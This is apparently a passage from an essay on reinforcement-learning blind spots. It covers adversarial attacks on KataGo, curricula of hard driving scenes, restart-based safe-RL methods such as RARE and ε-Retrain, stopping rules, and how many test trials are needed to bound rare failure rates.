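The most thorough test of whether practice in a rare situation removes a blind spot comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it because KataGo doesn't detect that the group is vulnerable. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and one of the paper's authors learned to carry it out by hand.

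Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the original attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacker is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. They suspect that self-play caused this weakness in KataGo, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. KataGo did not train from expert states, so this is not direct evidence about expert resets. But it does support the last two steps of the argument, because a program that was superhuman on average failed in positions it had hardly practised, and an opponent who knew about those positions could bring them about in nearly every game.

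In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved program. Using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the attacker raised its win rate back to 92% with only a slight variant of the old strategy. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but did worse against deeper search. The developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but another ring-shaped attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536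 search steps per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. The last attacker of the series did better against deep search, winning 42% at 65,536 steps. All of these attacks again used ring-shaped groups, and the differences between them hardly matter to a human player. A program built on a different kind of neural network had the same weakness, so the network's design does not seem to be the cause.

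Starting games inside a hazard therefore taught the program to handle that hazard, with little downside, but what it learned carried over poorly to similar hazards. AlphaZero had shown the same pattern with Penrose's chess positions. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program, but in their experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Go is also a harsh test, because the attacker searches for weaknesses that the defence has missed. Icy roads do not change in response to a driver's training, so a driving policy may need to handle only the icy conditions that actually occur.

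### Hard moments in recorded driving

Recordings of expert driving can show how much danger expert data leave out. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used more than 14,000 hours of driving by the self-driving car company Waymo's fleet, split into over five million ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of these segments, the recording car was the only thing moving on the road.

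They first trained a network to predict how difficult each segment is, using recorded situations that other driving programs had replayed in simulation, labeled by whether they ended in a collision or near miss. They then sorted the segments into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty and trained driving policies on different mixtures of these groups. The policies learned by imitation, without a given reward, so this was not ordinary reinforcement learning, but choosing segments played the same role as choosing starting states. Every policy below trained on a tenth of the data, and each figure is an average over ten runs on an unselected test set.

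| Training segments | Collisions | Any failure | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth only | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth only | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| All groups, hard ones favoured throughout | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| All groups, share of hard ones rising | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on the full dataset gave a 1.46% collision rate, no real improvement over training on a random tenth of it. The expert recordings already contained useful difficult situations, but the easy ones outnumbered them. Even the 0.5% of segments with the highest difficulty scores would amount to some 25,000 examples, a supply that a laboratory with a few dozen demonstrations doesn't have.

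Too much emphasis on difficult segments could hurt performance in easy ones. The policies in the third and fourth rows collided much less in the hardest test segments, but in the easy ones they did no better than the random mixture and sometimes did worse, especially at following the route and staying on the road. In the fourth row, the hardest group supplied about 57% of the training examples. In the last row, its share rose from 10% to about 35%, and that policy did well in both the easy and the hardest segments. The differences in overall failures between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

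These recordings show situations that an expert came through safely. They provide little evidence about the states that follow a mistake no expert would make, and the blind-spot argument is strongest for those states.

Later driving projects also mix difficult and ordinary scenes. *CoopDistill* (2026), which trains connected cars to coordinate, tests an existing policy to select a fixed set of difficult scenes, ranking collisions first, then other failures, then long delays. It raises the share of these scenes as training proceeds. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) keeps a few easier scenarios so that the policy does not forget them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) criticizes methods that don't predict how the current policy will do in a scenario, because they may choose scenarios that don't suit the policy's ability.

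The choice of training scenes can change how a policy fails as well as how often. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained copies of one initial policy on three different distributions of traffic scenes, then gave them the same test. One took a narrow gap and hit another car, one avoided the conflict but swerved off the road, and one slowed down early and finished. The paper cautions that these cases do not show which feature of the training scenes made the difference.

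### Restarting where tests find weakness

A trainer who doesn't know the hazards in advance can look for them during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes *RARE*, a method that alternates between training and testing.

1. During training, store visited states that are unfamiliar or whose value the network estimates badly.
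2. Every 10,000 episodes, reduce the store to a small, varied set. Run the current policy many times from each of these states and from the task's own starts, and measure how often it succeeds.
3. Subtract that success rate from the best rate measured so far in similar states. The difference estimates the regret.
4. Start more of the next episodes in states with high regret.

A variant leaves the choice of starts alone and instead reuses the experience from high-regret starts more often.

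RARE was tested on Racetrack, a game in which a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall and its accelerator sometimes fails. On one map, RARE reached the finish with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states, and 0.50 for a standard algorithm that always began at the starting line. On an easier map, RARE did about as well as the other methods. The averages leave out training runs that never found the finish line, so they may overstate the performance of methods that often failed completely.

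As in the cheese mazes, choosing starting states by regret worked better than choosing them by poor performance alone. On a map with a stretch where even a perfect driver would often crash, a version of RARE that chose starts by failures spent too much of its training there. RARE also keeps using the task's own starts so that the policy does not forget them, and it gives more weight to stored states as performance from the task's own starts improves.

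An evaluation can find weaknesses only in the states from which it starts. An earlier version of the method chose among the task's own initial states, and Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, points out that this works only if those states cover much of the state space. The same limit would apply to a trainer who looked for weaknesses only in an expert's states. Storing states the learner has visited solves part of the problem, but it still misses hazards the learner has never met. According to Scherer (2025), experiments as of April 2025 had demonstrated RARE only in discrete settings such as grids.

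*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to continuous tasks. Whenever the learner breaks a safety rule, the program draws a small box around the state just before the violation and merges it with similar boxes. Each new episode begins inside one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise at an ordinary start. ε shrinks during training, so ordinary starts become more common.

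In tests that ran each method 50 times, the restarts cut the share of training steps in which one standard safety algorithm broke a speed limit from 57% to 4% for a simulated hopping robot, and from 33% to zero for a running one. In a power-grid task, the share of steps with violations rose from 44% to 59%, because restarting in an unstable grid caused more violations. A verification program measured how much of three collision-prone regions would still lead a navigation robot to crash. Policies trained with the restarts did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the regions came from the restart method's own training runs, which gave those policies an advantage.

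Marzari and colleagues compared their mixture of starts with ordinary starts, and the FILTER experiments compared mixtures by average performance. None of the studies described here compares expert-only starts with mixed starts on a rare hazard. The experiments show that practice inside a hazard can help, but not how large a blind spot expert-only starts leave.

### Stopping before danger

Some training methods keep the learner away from danger. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) ends an episode as soon as the learner leaves the set of states that an expert visits. The learner then gets no further reward, so it has a reason to stay inside the set, and it doesn't spend time exploring other states. People in robot laboratories do something similar when they press an emergency stop.

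Ainsworth and colleagues prove that if the set contains every state the expert ever visits, the best policy under this rule is at least as good as the expert. If the set leaves some of those states out,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H · Σ h(s)

where π̂ is the best policy under the rule, H is the length of an episode, and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits s at least once. The sum covers the states left out. If the expert enters a hazard in one of 10,000 episodes and episodes last 100 steps, leaving the hazard out costs at most 0.01 of a possible 100 points. In tests on a slippery grid, the rule made learning much faster and cost little in final performance.

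That reassuring figure depends on the theorem's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step. Under that assumption, the worst result of leaving the safe set is losing the rest of the episode's reward. A real crash may be thousands of times worse, in which case the guarantee helps only if something also stops the deployed system before it crashes. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest training on the restricted task first and then in the full environment, which would give the policy some experience outside the expert's states.

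A stop also has to leave the system somewhere safe. A robot arm in a laboratory can usually freeze safely, but a car on a motorway needs a second policy to take over. That policy needs practice in the states where it takes over, so it could have blind spots too.

Eysenbach and colleagues train such a second policy alongside the first to return the robot to its starting state. Before each action, the program estimates how well the second policy could return the robot afterward. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the second policy takes control. In a small grid, a stricter threshold reduced the number of resets from outside by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched it with half as many outside resets. With a simulated runner near a cliff,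 the method needed about a tenth as many outside resets as ordinary training and earned a higher final reward.

The estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states, where they matter most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several estimators and can block an action if any of them gives a low value. They expected this pessimistic rule to prevent more accidents but also to limit exploration.

Too much protection can stop a policy from learning its task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated agent had to pass through two gates. An older safety method pushed the agent back whenever it came close to the first gate, and most runs still could not get past that gate by the end of training. The paper's method plans safe actions that also make progress, which let the agent through.

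Gros and colleagues call their approach "risk-confronting", in contrast to methods that keep the learner away from danger. They point out that a learned danger detector may wrongly close off parts of the state space. Confronting danger requires a simulator in which crashes do little harm. On a physical robot, stopping early may be the only practical choice during training, but the protection must then stay in place once the robot is deployed.

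### Hazards the policy cannot see

Some blind spots have nothing to do with where training starts. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without ambulances. A car trained there has no input that distinguishes an ambulance from other traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. As with the cracked cup, no amount of practice can fix this, even from starts near ambulances.

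Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead teach the system when to ask for help. A person demonstrates the task or corrects the policy, and a second model learns to predict where the policy's actions are unacceptable. One bad outcome is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot, but even many good ones don't prove it is safe. If an ambulance is present in one in 1,000 situations that look alike, there is a 61% chance that 500 observations will contain none. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the policy can observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

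The findings on expert demonstrations are mixed. Demonstrations sometimes missed important errors that the policy would make, but in other cases they were enough for it to avoid the dangerous regions altogether. Corrections were more informative because the person giving them was judging the policy's own actions.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

An evaluation can easily miss a blind spot. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues observe in *PyDSMC* that researchers often judge a policy only by its training curves. Those curves can mislead. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), a robot learned to navigate without a map. After many successful rounds of training, its success rate suggested it had solved the task, but a separate measure of how well it obeyed the safety rules had dropped.

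A more careful test runs the finished policy many times in simulation and calculates how far the measured success rate could be from the true one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) calls this *statistical model checking*. In the final RARE evaluations, the estimated probability of reaching the finish was within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence. That margin is small enough to compare racing policies, but it is a thousand times larger than a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

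Showing that failures are that rare takes very many test episodes. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05. For p = 1/100,000, that takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

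Tests that start inside a known hazard need far fewer trials. Suppose an icy patch appears in one of every 10,000 drives. To keep crashes on ice below 1 in 100,000 drives, the policy must crash on fewer than one icy patch in ten. Since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05, 29 trials on ice without a crash are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If there are ten hazards, each as common as the ice, and the same limit covers all of them together, the policy must crash in fewer than one hazard in 100. Showing that takes about 300 trials without a crash, with the hazard picked at random for each trial.

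This reduction in trials depends on knowing how often the hazard occurs. If ice appears in one of 1,000 drives, the same 29 trials support a limit of only 1 in 10,000. The test starts must also resemble the way the hazard arises in use. A car may recover every time a tester starts it on ice at 30 kilometres an hour, but not when it drives onto the ice at 80. The result also covers only the hazards on the tester's list. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore tests both whether a trained policy avoids safety violations and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states.

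Go shows how a narrow test can mislead. The retrained KataGo would have beaten the original attacker in any number of trials, but it usually lost to a slight variant of that attacker.
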